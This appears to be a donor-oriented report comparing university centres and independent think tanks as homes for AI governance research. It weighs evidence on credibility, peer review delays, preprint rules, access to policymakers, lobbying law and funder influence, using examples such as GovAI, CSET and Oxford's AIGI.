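Researchers in Finland compared universities and think tanks in early 2025, in two experiments with 2,546 members of the public. In the first, people read a description of a research report from a university group, a think tank or the Finnish government, and rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100. The university group scored 8 points higher than the government, while the think tank scored 2 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. People also rated how desirable it was for the government to change policy because of the report. Here the university scored 3 points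 higher than the government, and the think tank 7.5 points lower. The university scored about 10 points higher than the think tank on both questions.

The university's lead over the government in perceived accuracy was 13 points for a report on inflation, but 5 for climate change and 7 for immigration. In the second experiment, on a proposal to ban demonstrations, a university's involvement made the ban about 4.5 points more acceptable than if the government had proposed it alone. It had no clear effect on how much support people expected the ban to get. Think tanks made no significant difference to acceptability or expected support.

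The Finnish results may exaggerate the gap because many of Finland's think tanks have visible ties to political parties. The Canadian results have the same problem. None of these experiments compares a university with an equally neutral think tank of similar reputation, which is the comparison a donor to AI governance would most want.

### What peer review checks

Part of the trust in academic research comes from peer review. A journal's editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who are usually anonymous and unpaid. The reviewers judge whether the method suits the question, whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether the author has missed important work. They seldom rerun the analysis or inspect the raw data, and they mostly assume the author is honest. They can't confirm that a policy recommendation is wise, because that depends on values, politics and guesses about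 the future.

Reviewers often disagree, too. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two committees independently judge the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. The committees reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. Passing peer review is some evidence that a paper has no glaring flaw, but a rejected paper may be just as good as an accepted one.

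AI governance research goes through several kinds of review, or none. Journals in political science, ethics and public policy generally use ordinary peer review. At most American law reviews, students choose the articles. They check footnotes closely but often don't send the argument to outside experts, so an article on AI liability can appear under a famous law school's name without any independent specialist having approved it. Conferences such as FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, use expert reviewers. So do the big machine learning conferences, but their reviewers are probably better at spotting a faulty experiment than a faulty reading of a statute.

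Much of the field's work appears as reports, policy briefs and preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. Think tanks often ask outside experts to comment on drafts, but the think tank chooses the experts and can ignore their comments. University centres publish unreviewed reports as well. Think tank researchers can submit to journals, though the wait may make their work less useful. A donor who values peer review can therefore ask for it at either kind of institution, and shouldn't assume that work with a university's logo has been peer reviewed.

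Officials may give little weight to the research methods that reviewers check. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,713 American local government employees. Each compared pairs of invented programme evaluations whose details varied at random, and said which programme, if any, they would recommend. A large effect made a programme 28 percentage points more likely to be recommended than no effect. Using a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, and increasing the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2. Favourable local politics added 8.9 points compared with unfavourable politics.

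The respondents also thought that studies with large effects were better conducted, even when the methods were the same. Only 0.7% of those invited took part, and 72% of the participants were Democrats or leaned that way, so the exact figures may not apply to officials in general. Spohn and colleagues did not vary who had done the research. But if officials give so little weight to methods, they probably need another way to decide what to believe, and the name on the cover is easy to use.

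### Does the advantage survive in Washington?

Polls have found for years that Republicans have much less confidence in universities than Democrats do. The best evidence on people who work in or around government is about their trust in scientists, many of whom work at universities. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, April 2025) reports a survey of about 3,500 members of the American political elite, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and political journalists. In that survey, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, while 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans trusted them completely.

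Trust in scientific institutions also split along party lines. On matters of public policy, 61% of Democratic elites and 23% of Republican elites rated the National Academies, which advise the government on science, as "very trustworthy". For the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, the figures were 41% and 8%. The survey almost certainly took place before most of the 2025 disputes over federal money for universities, so it can't show how they affected trust.

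Still, most of the Republicans trusted scientists at least partly, and they trusted them more than Republican voters did. Low trust in scientists also doesn't mean high trust in think tanks. In a preliminary analysis, Furnas and colleagues found that Republicans in Congress didn't rely more than Democrats on hearing witnesses from outside universities and research organisations. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones, but both parties evidently still invite academics.

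Much academic research reaches the government through think tanks. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced citations among about 2 million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited policy documents that drew on scientific papers, those documents came from think tanks more often than from other government bodies or international organisations. Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control, much as Spanish councils listened to their allies. Citations don't prove that anyone was persuaded, because a committee may look for a supportive report after it has made up its mind.

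A think tank may gain some credibility across party lines by relying on well-established academic work. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) examined scientific papers with at least two citations in congressional or think tank documents. Both sides cited only 6.7% of these papers, about half the share expected if party made no difference. The papers cited by both sides tended to be older, more highly cited by other scientists, and less likely to be preprints. Think tank documents that cited them received 37% more policy citations than similar documents that cited only one side's science, and the difference was 65% for right-leaning think tanks. This is only a correlation, and careful think tanks may both choose better sources and write better reports.

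AI governance research is badly placed to benefit from this. Its literature is young and full of preprints, and both sides cited the same computer science papers at only 20% to 25% of the expected rate, compared with about half for economics papers. Furnas said in Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers* that the two parties seem to share less science on more political topics. The congressional documents end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they contain little of the current debate about AI. If AI becomes as partisan as climate change, a university name will probably help less with Republicans than it does now.

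The academic advantage probably persists in Washington, but it is weaker and more uneven. It should be strongest among Democrats and perhaps career civil servants. Republicans may still find a university more believable than a left-leaning think tank, but there is no good reason to expect them to find it more believable than a conservative one.

### From Canada and Spain to AI policy

The Canadian results probably apply best to career officials in ministries and regulators, such as those working on AI in London or Brussels. Like Doberstein's analysts, these officials read research from many outside groups and brief ministers of different parties. The results apply less well to congressional staff, who work for politicians and can choose sources that suit them.

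Another difference, which could matter more, is that Doberstein's analysts had only a short text and a name to go on. AI governance is a small field, and an official who deals with AI every week will often know the researchers personally or remember whether their last report was any good. The more a reader knows about an author, the less the institution's name should count. A university name should therefore help a new group with no record the most. GovAI has been publishing for years and needs one less, although the name may still help with a minister or journalist who has never heard of GovAI.

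The Spanish trial is a more distant comparison because the councillors received unsolicited emails about Wikipedia, recommending a free and uncontroversial change, whereas AI rules can cost companies a great deal and experts disagree about the underlying risks. García-Hombrados and colleagues suspect that political alignment matters more when the evidence itself is in dispute. If they are right, their trial understates how much political alignment would matter for AI. But officials who work on AI often ask for advice, which may make them more open to it than the councillors were.

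A donor could test much of this directly by having several hundred congressional staff read the same short briefing on AI, with each copy attributed to a university, a neutral think tank or a partisan one. The staff would consent to a study of policy research and receive an explanation afterwards. This would repeat Doberstein's experiment with a different subject and different readers, and it would probably cost far less than founding a centre in the wrong place.

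## How much time does peer review cost?

Peer review in the social sciences often takes a year or more, and by then a report on the newest AI models may be out of date. But researchers can publish before review, so the delay does the most harm when readers or employers wait for the journal version.

### Delays by field

Articles in business and economics took an average of just under 18 months from submission to publication, twice as long as in chemistry, according to *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (Björk and Solomon, 2013). The other social sciences and the humanities were also among the slowest fields. The study used the dates printed on 2,700 articles, 20 from each of 135 journals drawn at random from Scopus, a large index of academic publications. The averages leave out the time a paper spends at journals that reject it. The sample also includes only journals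 that print submission dates, and more than half of it came from two big publishers.

Leading journals can be slower still. In *Publishing Economics*, Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022) found that, for articles published in 2012 and 2013, five top economics journals took more than two years on average just to accept a paper. Three leading journals in political science and psychology, probably a better guide to AI governance, took slightly over a year. Economics was no faster in 2020.

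There is much less data on law. American law reviews let authors submit an article to several journals at once, so a rejection doesn't have to restart the process. Björk and Solomon found no study that measured the delay, though the judge Richard Posner and others have described it as much shorter than in other fields.

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which have fixed dates. NeurIPS, for example, took papers in May 2025, announced decisions in September and met in December. On that timetable, which is not a measured average, authors waited about four months for a decision and seven for the conference. An author whose paper is rejected has to wait for another conference's deadline.

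### Where the months go

Much of the delay comes from authors. Hadavand and colleagues obtained the full editorial history of 241 articles from three top economics journals. The typical article went through three rounds of submission. Articles of middling speed spent about 10 months with the journal and 10 with their authors, who were revising them or doing something else. The slowest articles spent 18 months with the journal and 26 with their authors. A donor might therefore save some of this time by paying for a research assistant or a break from teaching, without any change at the journal.

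Journals can also limit revision. Since 2007, *Economic Inquiry* has let authors choose a fast track, on which the editor accepts or rejects the paper without asking for major changes. Among accepted papers, the slowest tenth took at least 7.5 months on the fast track and at least 17 months on the regular one. The acceptance rates were almost the same, at 15.9% and 14.9%, and the fast-track papers later received more citations. But more successful authors tended to choose the fast track, so the policy may not explain the extra citations.

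### Publishing before review

Researchers can post a preprint within days of finishing it, and economists have long used working paper series in the same way. Hadavand and colleagues released their study of slow publishing as a discussion paper in 2021. A journal had accepted it by June 2022 and printed it in 2024.

Working papers may not fully solve the problem of peer-review delays. Universities and journalists give unreviewed work less credit, and there are so many working papers that readers struggle to keep up. Journal acceptance also helps researchers establish their credentials when they advise on policy. Officials can therefore have access to a preprint long before they are willing to rely on it.

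Think tanks can arrange their own reviews. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 28 publications, reports and working papers together. It doesn't describe a standard review procedure, but it does describe an unusually thorough review of a report by GovAI's Luca Righetti on whether AI could make bioterrorism more likely. Righetti estimated that if AI helped many more science graduates make a dangerous pathogen and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) reviewed the report and reached similar central estimates, though with high uncertainty.

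Journal reviewers seldom produce their own estimates like this. But one careful review doesn't show that GovAI checks all its reports as closely. CSET typically thanks outside reviewers by name in its papers, so readers can see who commented, but not what they objected to or whether the authors changed anything. A donor can ask either organisation whether anyone can stop a report that fails review.

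### arXiv's rule on review and position papers

Much AI research first appears on arXiv, a preprint server. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science category now considers review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them. Review by a conference workshop generally isn't enough.

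arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", as 404 Media reported. Language models had made such papers easy to produce, and arXiv's volunteer moderators couldn't check the quality of them all. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an old policy. It had never officially accepted either kind of paper, but moderators had let some in at their discretion. The restriction doesn't cover ordinary research papers, including those on technology's effects on society, according to The Decoder.

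A governance paper with new data should still qualify for arXiv. GovAI's *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems*, for instance, reports the views of experts. But moderators could class a paper that argues for a new regulator as a position paper. They might also treat GovAI's *What Does the Public Think About AI?* as a review article because it compiles existing studies and polls, though it also introduces a new database. A think tank that publishes mostly proposals and summaries will find arXiv much less useful than one that runs surveys or builds datasets.

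Authors without a journal can still post papers on their employer's website or SSRN, a repository popular with lawyers and social scientists. The Stanford Digital Repository invites Stanford authors to deposit papers that arXiv now refuses and gives each paper a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes it easier to find and cite. This is only a small advantage of working at a university, since anyone can get a DOI from Zenodo, a free repository run by CERN. Missing the computer scientists who look for new work on arXiv is probably a greater loss. To reach them, authors can try a conference first. NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, have both run tracks for position papers.

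SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further. According to its director, Cohen (2026), it turned away most papers on AI, including theories about AI's future, for about three months from November 2025. It accepted some empirical research on AI in society case by case. SocArXiv then adopted a policy meant to keep out fraudulent and machine-written work without overloading its moderators.

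University researchers have also lost a small privilege at arXiv. Since 21 January 2026, new authors have needed more than an institutional email address to qualify to submit, according to arXiv's *latest news* page.

### One paper's timeline

In December 2022 Jonas Schuett, a GovAI researcher who now publishes as Jonas Freund, posted the preprint *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*. It analysed Article 9 of the European Union's draft AI law, which would require developers of high-risk systems to manage their risks. The *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published the article online in early 2023 and included it in its 2024 volume.

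| Date | Model releases | Policy decisions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022: preprint | ChatGPT is days old | EU governments agree their position on the AI Act |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 and the first Claude | |
| June 2023 | | European Parliament adopts its position on the Act |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | |
| October 2023 | | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| November 2023 | | Governments meet at Bletchley for the first AI Safety Summit |
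| December 2023 | Gemini | EU negotiators reach a political agreement on the Act |
| 2024: journal volume | | The Act becomes law |

Peer review delayed the article by less than the gap between the preprint and the volume suggests. The finished article was online long before it received its final page numbers, and the preprint's date may not be the date of submission. Both the preprint and the online version came out before the European Parliament adopted its position. If the article had first appeared in the 2024 volume, it would have come out too late for the negotiations over the law it analysed.

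Companies released GPT-4, Claude, Llama 2 and Gemini within about a year of the preprint. At that pace, a paper about one model's abilities is likely to be out of date by the time a journal publishes it.

Forecasts can go out of date just as quickly. In another 2025 study, GovAI researchers and their co-authors asked experts and forecasters how improving language models would affect the risk of an epidemic. The models had already passed capability thresholds that the experts didn't expect them to reach until after 2030. An article that reported only the forecasts would have been misleading even if it had been published immediately.

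### When slower work is better

Some questions don't depend much on the newest model. A study of how inspectors could verify a treaty, or how courts should divide liability between a developer and its customers, may stay useful for years. Article 9 of the final AI Act still deals with risk management, so much of Schuett's analysis should still be relevant. Righetti's method for turning test results into risk estimates may also remain useful after the estimates are out of date.

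Waiting for peer review can also keep a mistake from reaching a minister. An official who acts on a preprint may not hear if reviewers later find a serious error, and a law is harder to correct than a paper. This matters most when the work supports an expensive or irreversible decision.

The study by Hadavand and colleagues gives little reason to think that extra time alone improves papers. Articles that went through a third round of submission later received more citations than those that needed only two, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. For a given number of rounds, extra months at the journal made no difference to citations once the researchers compared articles within the same journal, and extra months with the authors went with fewer citations. However, citations measure attention rather than accuracy, and weaker papers may have needed more work.

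### University staff who publish quickly

Slow university administration can delay a hire or a contract, but it doesn't usually stop a researcher from posting a report. CSET's staff work for Georgetown, and they publish on current events much as an independent think tank would. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes analysis that helped policymakers understand the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and work on newly introduced AI bills. CSET also publishes more detailed research. For another report that year, its researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese defence contract awards.

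Academics can also publish through a think tank. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and a member of GovAI's board, published *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* through GovAI in 2025.

Career incentives probably explain more of the difference in speed than legal form does. A junior academic needs accepted journal articles to get a permanent post, and Hadavand and colleagues note that universities give little credit even for an invitation to revise and resubmit. The same incentives can also make academics hurry. At *Economic Inquiry*, authors were over a third more likely to choose the fast track if one of them had finished a doctorate five to ten years earlier, when many economists face a decision on tenure or promotion.

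CSET employs many research analysts and fellows, whose careers presumably depend less on journal articles than those of junior professors do. A donor who wants fast work from a university could fund posts like these and ask the centre to count policy reports in promotion decisions. Moving the same people to an independent think tank might not make them work faster if they hope to return to academia, because they would still need journal articles.

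## Which home gets closer to policymakers?

University centres and independent think tanks both reach the officials who write AI policy, and the evidence doesn't clearly show that either gets closer. A group's office locations and staff seem to matter more.

Researchers have four main routes to policymakers. Officials ask them for a briefing, or a committee invites them to testify. Official documents cite their work. Staff take jobs in government or work there on secondment, meaning on loan from their employer. A group can also hold events that officials attend. Events are probably the weakest sign of influence, because an official can attend a conference and ignore everything said there.

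### What the organisations report

CSET, GovAI and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) have described their own work in 2025. AIGI's entries in the table come from its *Autumn Newsletter* (2025) and the Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026).

| Route | CSET | GovAI | AIGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony and requested advice | Two appearances before Congress; briefings for congressional staff and for American and allied agencies | Vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI; advice to policymakers in the UK, EU and US | A researcher helped draft the same EU code |
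| Staff in government | No figures | Secondments to the UK's science and technology department and the OECD; about 60% of former fellows in AI governance jobs a year later | Affiliates in senior roles at the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Events with officials | A conference with the chairman of the House committee on China | An event with the UK's AI minister and the prime minister's AI adviser | A dialogue in New Delhi with India's principal scientific adviser |

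The three organisations give more examples than totals, and none counts how often official documents cite it. GovAI's 60% figure includes jobs at companies and think tanks, so the share in government must be lower. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted about 80 fellows, so the people it selected might have found such jobs anyway.

AIGI's affiliates often work elsewhere. Those who joined in 2025 included a programme specialist at GovAI and a fellow at RAND, a large independent research organisation. An affiliate at the EU AI Office therefore may not have moved there from Oxford.

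Independent think tanks in Washington testify too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, was on the witness list for a House hearing on AI regulation in May 2025, according to R Street's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*. But Republicans controlled the House, and many of them wanted the light regulation R Street was arguing for. R Street's politics may have mattered more to the invitation than its independence from a university.

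### Who testifies on AI in Congress?

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Seventeen witnesses testified at the first five. Eight worked for technology companies, five were professors, three represented the media and one was a state official. None came from an independent policy think tank. Leach also classes two of the professors, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as partly from industry, which would bring the industry total to ten.

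The professors included CHAI's Stuart Russell. Russell and Bengio are among the best-known computer scientists in the world and would probably have been invited wherever they worked. Helen Toner of CSET testified at the sixth hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives". She had been on OpenAI's board when it briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and the senators presumably wanted to hear about that as well as research at Georgetown.

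Think tanks did better than university centres at two House hearings in 2025. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) lists three witnesses for a September hearing, two from independent think tanks (the Foundation for American Innovation and the Brookings Institution) and one from a trade association. For the May hearing, R Street lists Thierer and a witness from the US Chamber of Commerce.

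The majority party chooses most of the witnesses at a congressional hearing. Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 and 2024, and Republicans controlled the House in 2025, so the contrast could come from the parties, the chambers or the subjects of the hearings. These hearings are too few to show a shift from universities to think tanks, especially as Furnas and colleagues found no sign in broader witness data that Republicans rely more on people from outside research.

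Industry is also well represented in less formal settings. Guests at the Senate's second AI Insight Forum included the investor Marc Andreessen, the heads of several companies and a trade union's technology institute, according to *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office. University centres and think tanks both have to compete with companies for a seat.

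### What official documents cite

Citations are easier to count than private briefings. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) describes the contents of Overton, a large database of policy documents. Think tanks produced 6% of the documents, and 31% of theirs cite at least one scholarly work, compared with 20.9% of those from intergovernmental organisations.

Kim and colleagues used the same database and found that think tanks are the American government's largest source of policy documents based on science, and that Congress relied on them especially heavily. However, the study had no separate category for universities, and its definition of a think tank allows for groups affiliated with a larger institution, so CSET could count as one. The results therefore don't show that independent think tanks get more citations than university centres.

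A professor's article can reach a committee directly or through a think tank report that cites it. The direct route depends partly on which party controls the committee. Furnas and colleagues found that when a congressional committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents cited science an average of 196 more times over the next two-year term. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were also more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

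The two sides often cite different research on the same subject. Furnas and colleagues compared a document on the minimum wage from the left-of-centre Urban Institute with one from the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute. The Urban Institute document cited several papers on how minimum wages affect the distribution of income, while the other cited almost nothing but research on jobs and labour supply. Of the 62 papers cited in total, only one appeared in both documents.

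A university centre that publishes an article and leaves others to summarise it has little control over which findings reach a committee. A think tank that writes its own brief has more control, but if it clearly favours one party, committees run by the other will probably cite it less. Think tanks without a clear ideology, such as RAND, may partly avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues found that both left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks cited these organisations more in documents that drew on science.

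Kim and colleagues caution that citations miss private briefings, staff moves and social networks, which are how small research groups mostly reach policymakers. Their data also end in September 2021, before most of the current debate about AI.

### Do politicians want research?

Access to politicians is of little use if they don't want research or can't act on it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on this, run with a national association of municipalities in Brazil, where mayors have wide powers over local policy.

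In the first experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve children's test scores. Each official had tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn the result of a real evaluation. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They gave up more for studies with large samples, but no more for studies from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's. Officials who learned a result generally moved their estimates towards it, although about a quarter didn't change theirs.

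The second experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention attended by 1,818 mayors, the researchers invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers. Earlier trials had found that such letters increase tax payments. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending letters. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Since most of the invited mayors did not attend, the invitation raised adoption by only about 4 points.

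These results are encouraging for anyone who briefs politicians, but the conditions were favourable. The mayors' own association hosted the session, and the policy was cheap and simple, while few proposals for regulating AI are either. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well. They point out that politicians might respond differently to a local think tank.

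Officials don't always prefer to hear from prestigious foreign researchers. Guedes-Neto, in *Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence*, describes a trial that invited nearly 9,000 national officials in Peru, India and Tanzania to training on a website that summarises hundreds of randomised trials. Some invitations came from American researchers and others from similar local researchers. Peruvian officials responded more to the Americans, but officials in India and Tanzania did not.

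The researchers also told some officials that others in their ministry had already expressed interest. This made them less interested, perhaps because they expected to get the information from a colleague or felt the colleague already had the advantage. A research group might therefore do better to offer a team its own briefing than to tell it how many others have had one. All the invitations came from academics, so we can't tell from the trial whether a think tank would have had more replies.

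Training can increase politicians' demand for research, at least a little. In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) surveyed 3,521 local politicians and found that the main obstacles were not knowing enough about how to judge and apply evidence, and political incentives that often didn't favour using it. Pereira and Zelizer then ran a trial with 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the UK. Some took a two-hour course on using evidence, and the rest took a two-hour course on citizens' assemblies. The evidence course improved statistical literacy and made politicians willing to pay more for evidence, but political constraints still affected how they used it.

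GovAI planned its own part-time policy course for autumn 2026, open to US congressional and executive branch staff. Universities have experience in teaching, but GovAI's plan shows that an independent group can also teach officials.

### What counts as lobbying?

American law allows university centres and think tanks to lobby, within limits. Private universities and most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. They can't support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of their activities. Because the law doesn't define "substantial", a charity can choose a fixed spending limit instead. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. An American charity that spent $11.9 million a year, as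 GovAI did in 2025, could spend up to $745,000 on lobbying.

The maximum applies to the whole organisation. A university that spends $2 billion a year would have the same $1 million limit as a think tank that spends $17 million, and its policy centre would have to share that with the medical school and every other department. Large universities therefore have good reason to stay with the vaguer rule and control who lobbies in their name. State universities such as Berkeley are public bodies, so state law and their own policies may matter more than the tax code.

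Much of what policy researchers do isn't lobbying in this sense, because the tax rules cover only attempts to influence legislation. Phoning a senator's office to ask for a vote on a bill counts as lobbying. Advising the Commerce Department on a regulation doesn't, nor does giving testimony that a committee has requested in writing or publishing a nonpartisan study that sets out the facts fully and fairly, even if the study reaches a conclusion about a bill. A group's funding can limit its lobbying more than its legal status does, since private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying and federal grants can't pay for it.

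CSET could therefore do some lobbying, subject to Georgetown's rules, but it presents itself as an analyst, not an advocate. It calls its approach "independent of government, funder or ideological perspectives" and wants its staff to be trusted advisers to the national security community. This is partly to protect its access, because CSET briefs agencies whose leaders change with the president, and if it campaigned for one party's bill, the other party might stop listening. Being part of a university is probably another reason for caution, since Georgetown would share the blame for a political fight.

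CSET's researchers still express opinions. In 2025 three of them wrote in The Hill that Congress would "shoot itself in the foot" by stopping states from regulating AI. Another told the BBC that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan included promising recommendations that CSET researchers had made to the government. CSET seems to let its researchers publish their views but not organise campaigns for them, and an independent think tank that wants to work with both parties could do the same.

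### Moving closer to the capital

GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021 but kept its office in the city until April 2025, when it moved to King's Cross in central London. That November it held an event there on the two years since the Bletchley summit. The speakers included Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, and Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser.

GovAI then expanded to Washington, running its first fellowship there in October 2025 after taking on two researchers to work on American policy. It planned to open a permanent office there in 2026 for the fellowships and a growing group of researchers, and to produce more work tailored to American policymakers.

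GovAI's board could approve these moves without asking a host department, but they were expensive. In 2025, GovAI spent $2.4 million, about 20% of its total spending, on facilities and equipment, including fitting out the London office. GovAI doesn't say how many officials it met before and after leaving Oxford, so readers can't tell from its own figures how much the move helped.

Georgetown's campus is in Washington, which gives CSET an advantage over other university centres in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley. AIGI, which is based in Oxford, holds workshops abroad instead. In 2025 it met government representatives from France, Japan and Singapore in Geneva, and experts from China, Britain and the United States in Shanghai. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the EU AI Office, was an invited speaker at its workshop in Vancouver.

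Travel works well for international diplomacy, where most participants are away from home, but less well when a congressional aide has half an hour free at short notice and wants someone to explain a bill. A university centre could rent a small office in the capital for such meetings, but it would need its university's permission and someone senior enough to run the office.

### The home or the people?

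The EU's code of practice, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act, allows a rough comparison because people from both kinds of home helped draft it. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an independent think tank, was a vice-chair, and Marta Ziosi of AIGI, a university centre, also took part. Anderljung had already worked in the UK Cabinet Office on secondment, and that experience would probably have been useful to the drafters whoever employed him.

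Many of the same people are also involved with both kinds of institution. Toner runs CSET and sits on GovAI's board. Henry de Zoete, who used to advise the British prime minister on AI, is a senior adviser at AIGI and spoke at GovAI's Bletchley event. Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce, gave the main speech at CSET's spring symposium in 2025 and joined its new advisory board that October. People move between the two so easily that it's hard to say whether university affiliation or independence accounts for these connections.

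A group's home does affect whom it can attract. A think tank can offer a former official a well-paid job without asking for a doctorate or a list of journal articles. A university may find that harder, but it can offer a title, and De Zoete, for example, is also a visiting fellow at AIGI. AIGI can also train its own specialists, and seven new doctoral students joined its technical governance programme in 2025. Some may be working in government by the end of the decade, but hiring someone who has just left government is a faster way to gain access.

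Secondments bring researchers even closer to policymakers, because researchers learn how a department makes decisions and which questions it can't answer. Secondments also raise the question of whether a donor should pay for people who work inside government. A university can arrange them just as well as a think tank can, if its contracts allow them and someone covers the researcher's teaching.

Personal access can disappear with one resignation or one election. A group that depends on a former official's contacts may lose most of its access when that person leaves, whereas a group with a good reputation can send someone else to the next briefing. The available evidence can't separate the effect of personal contacts from that of a group's reputation very well. A better study would follow researchers who changed employers and compare how often officials asked for their advice before and after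 the move. GovAI's database of its former fellows' careers would be a reasonable starting point for such a study.

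## Which home is freer from its funders?

Neither home reliably protects researchers from the people who pay for their work. Tenured professors have the best protection, because the university pays their salaries whatever a donor thinks of their findings. But many AI governance researchers at universities have fixed-term contracts and, like think tank staff, can lose their jobs when a grant ends.

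### Influence without instructions

A funder can influence research without telling researchers what to conclude. It can pay for some topics and ignore others, or support people who already share its views. If a group can't survive without its next grant, the staff may also avoid upsetting the funder without being asked.

Tobacco companies used all of these methods, and documents from later lawsuits revealed much of what they did. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the industry's research council gave hundreds of millions of dollars to university scientists. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, such as the basic science of cancer. The companies also looked for potentially sympathetic scientists, including Europeans with no previous tobacco links who could testify against rules on second-hand smoke. In Canada, Imperial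 Tobacco stopped funding a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

The tobacco companies did this deliberately. A philanthropist who believes that one problem matters most can have a similar effect on a small field without intending to, because researchers apply for the grants that exist. Outsiders will struggle to detect this because each paper may be honest and competent.

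### What each safeguard can block

A tenured professor has a permanent post and can lose it only for a serious reason, so they can criticise a donor or study an unfashionable topic and keep their salary. But tenure doesn't pay for a team. Britain ended tenure for new academic appointments in the late 1980s, so senior academics at Oxford and Cambridge rely on permanent contracts and legal protections for academic freedom instead.

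University conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with personal interests. They can require researchers to declare shares in an AI company and can bar them from holding two jobs. They seldom cover a grant that pays for a whole centre, because nobody at the centre personally profits from it.

A nonprofit's board can turn down a gift, refuse to appoint a donor's favourite candidate and save money for a bad year. But board members are also responsible for keeping the organisation solvent, which gives them a reason not to annoy its largest donor.

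| What the funder decides | Tenure | University conflict rules | Nonprofit board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which topics to pay for | Lets a professor study other topics, but without a team | Little effect | Can refuse a grant if the group has other money |
| Which people to support | Protects only people who already have it | Can bar second jobs and require disclosure | Chooses the director |
| Whether to renew a grant | Protects the professor's salary, not the team's | No effect | Can build up savings |

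A junior researcher whose salary comes from the grant gets little help from any of these, unless the board has saved enough to pay for another year.

### CSET's donors and GovAI's conflict policy

CSET lists its donors by how much they have given.

| Amount | Number of donors | Companies and company-backed funds among them |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | 1 (Open Philanthropy) | None |
| $1 million to $10 million | 6 | Google.org |
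| $500,000 to $1 million | 1 | None |
| $200,000 to $500,000 | 6 | Frontier Model Forum AI Safety Fund |
| $15,000 to $200,000 | 10 | Apple, Google Research, Leidos, Microsoft, Scale AI |
| $2,500 to $15,000 | 6 | Domino Data Lab, Forterra, Nvidia |

Based on the bands, the 29 smaller donors gave between about $8 million and $66 million in total. Open Philanthropy's grants of 2019 and 2021 came to $97 million, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). If the list covers all gifts since CSET's founding, Open Philanthropy has supplied at least 60% of the money and possibly more than 90%.

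Nvidia has a great deal at stake in American rules on chip exports, but CSET could easily replace a gift of less than $15,000. Google.org's gift could be several hundred times larger. Even so, losing Open Philanthropy would plainly hurt CSET the most.

CSET says it accepts money only from donors who respect its intellectual independence. It reviews its register of staff interests twice a year and whenever a project begins, and it can add a disclosure to a report or remove someone from a project. These rules would help if an analyst owned Nvidia shares, but they don't reduce CSET's dependence on its main funder. Because the register is internal, outsiders can't check how well the rules work.

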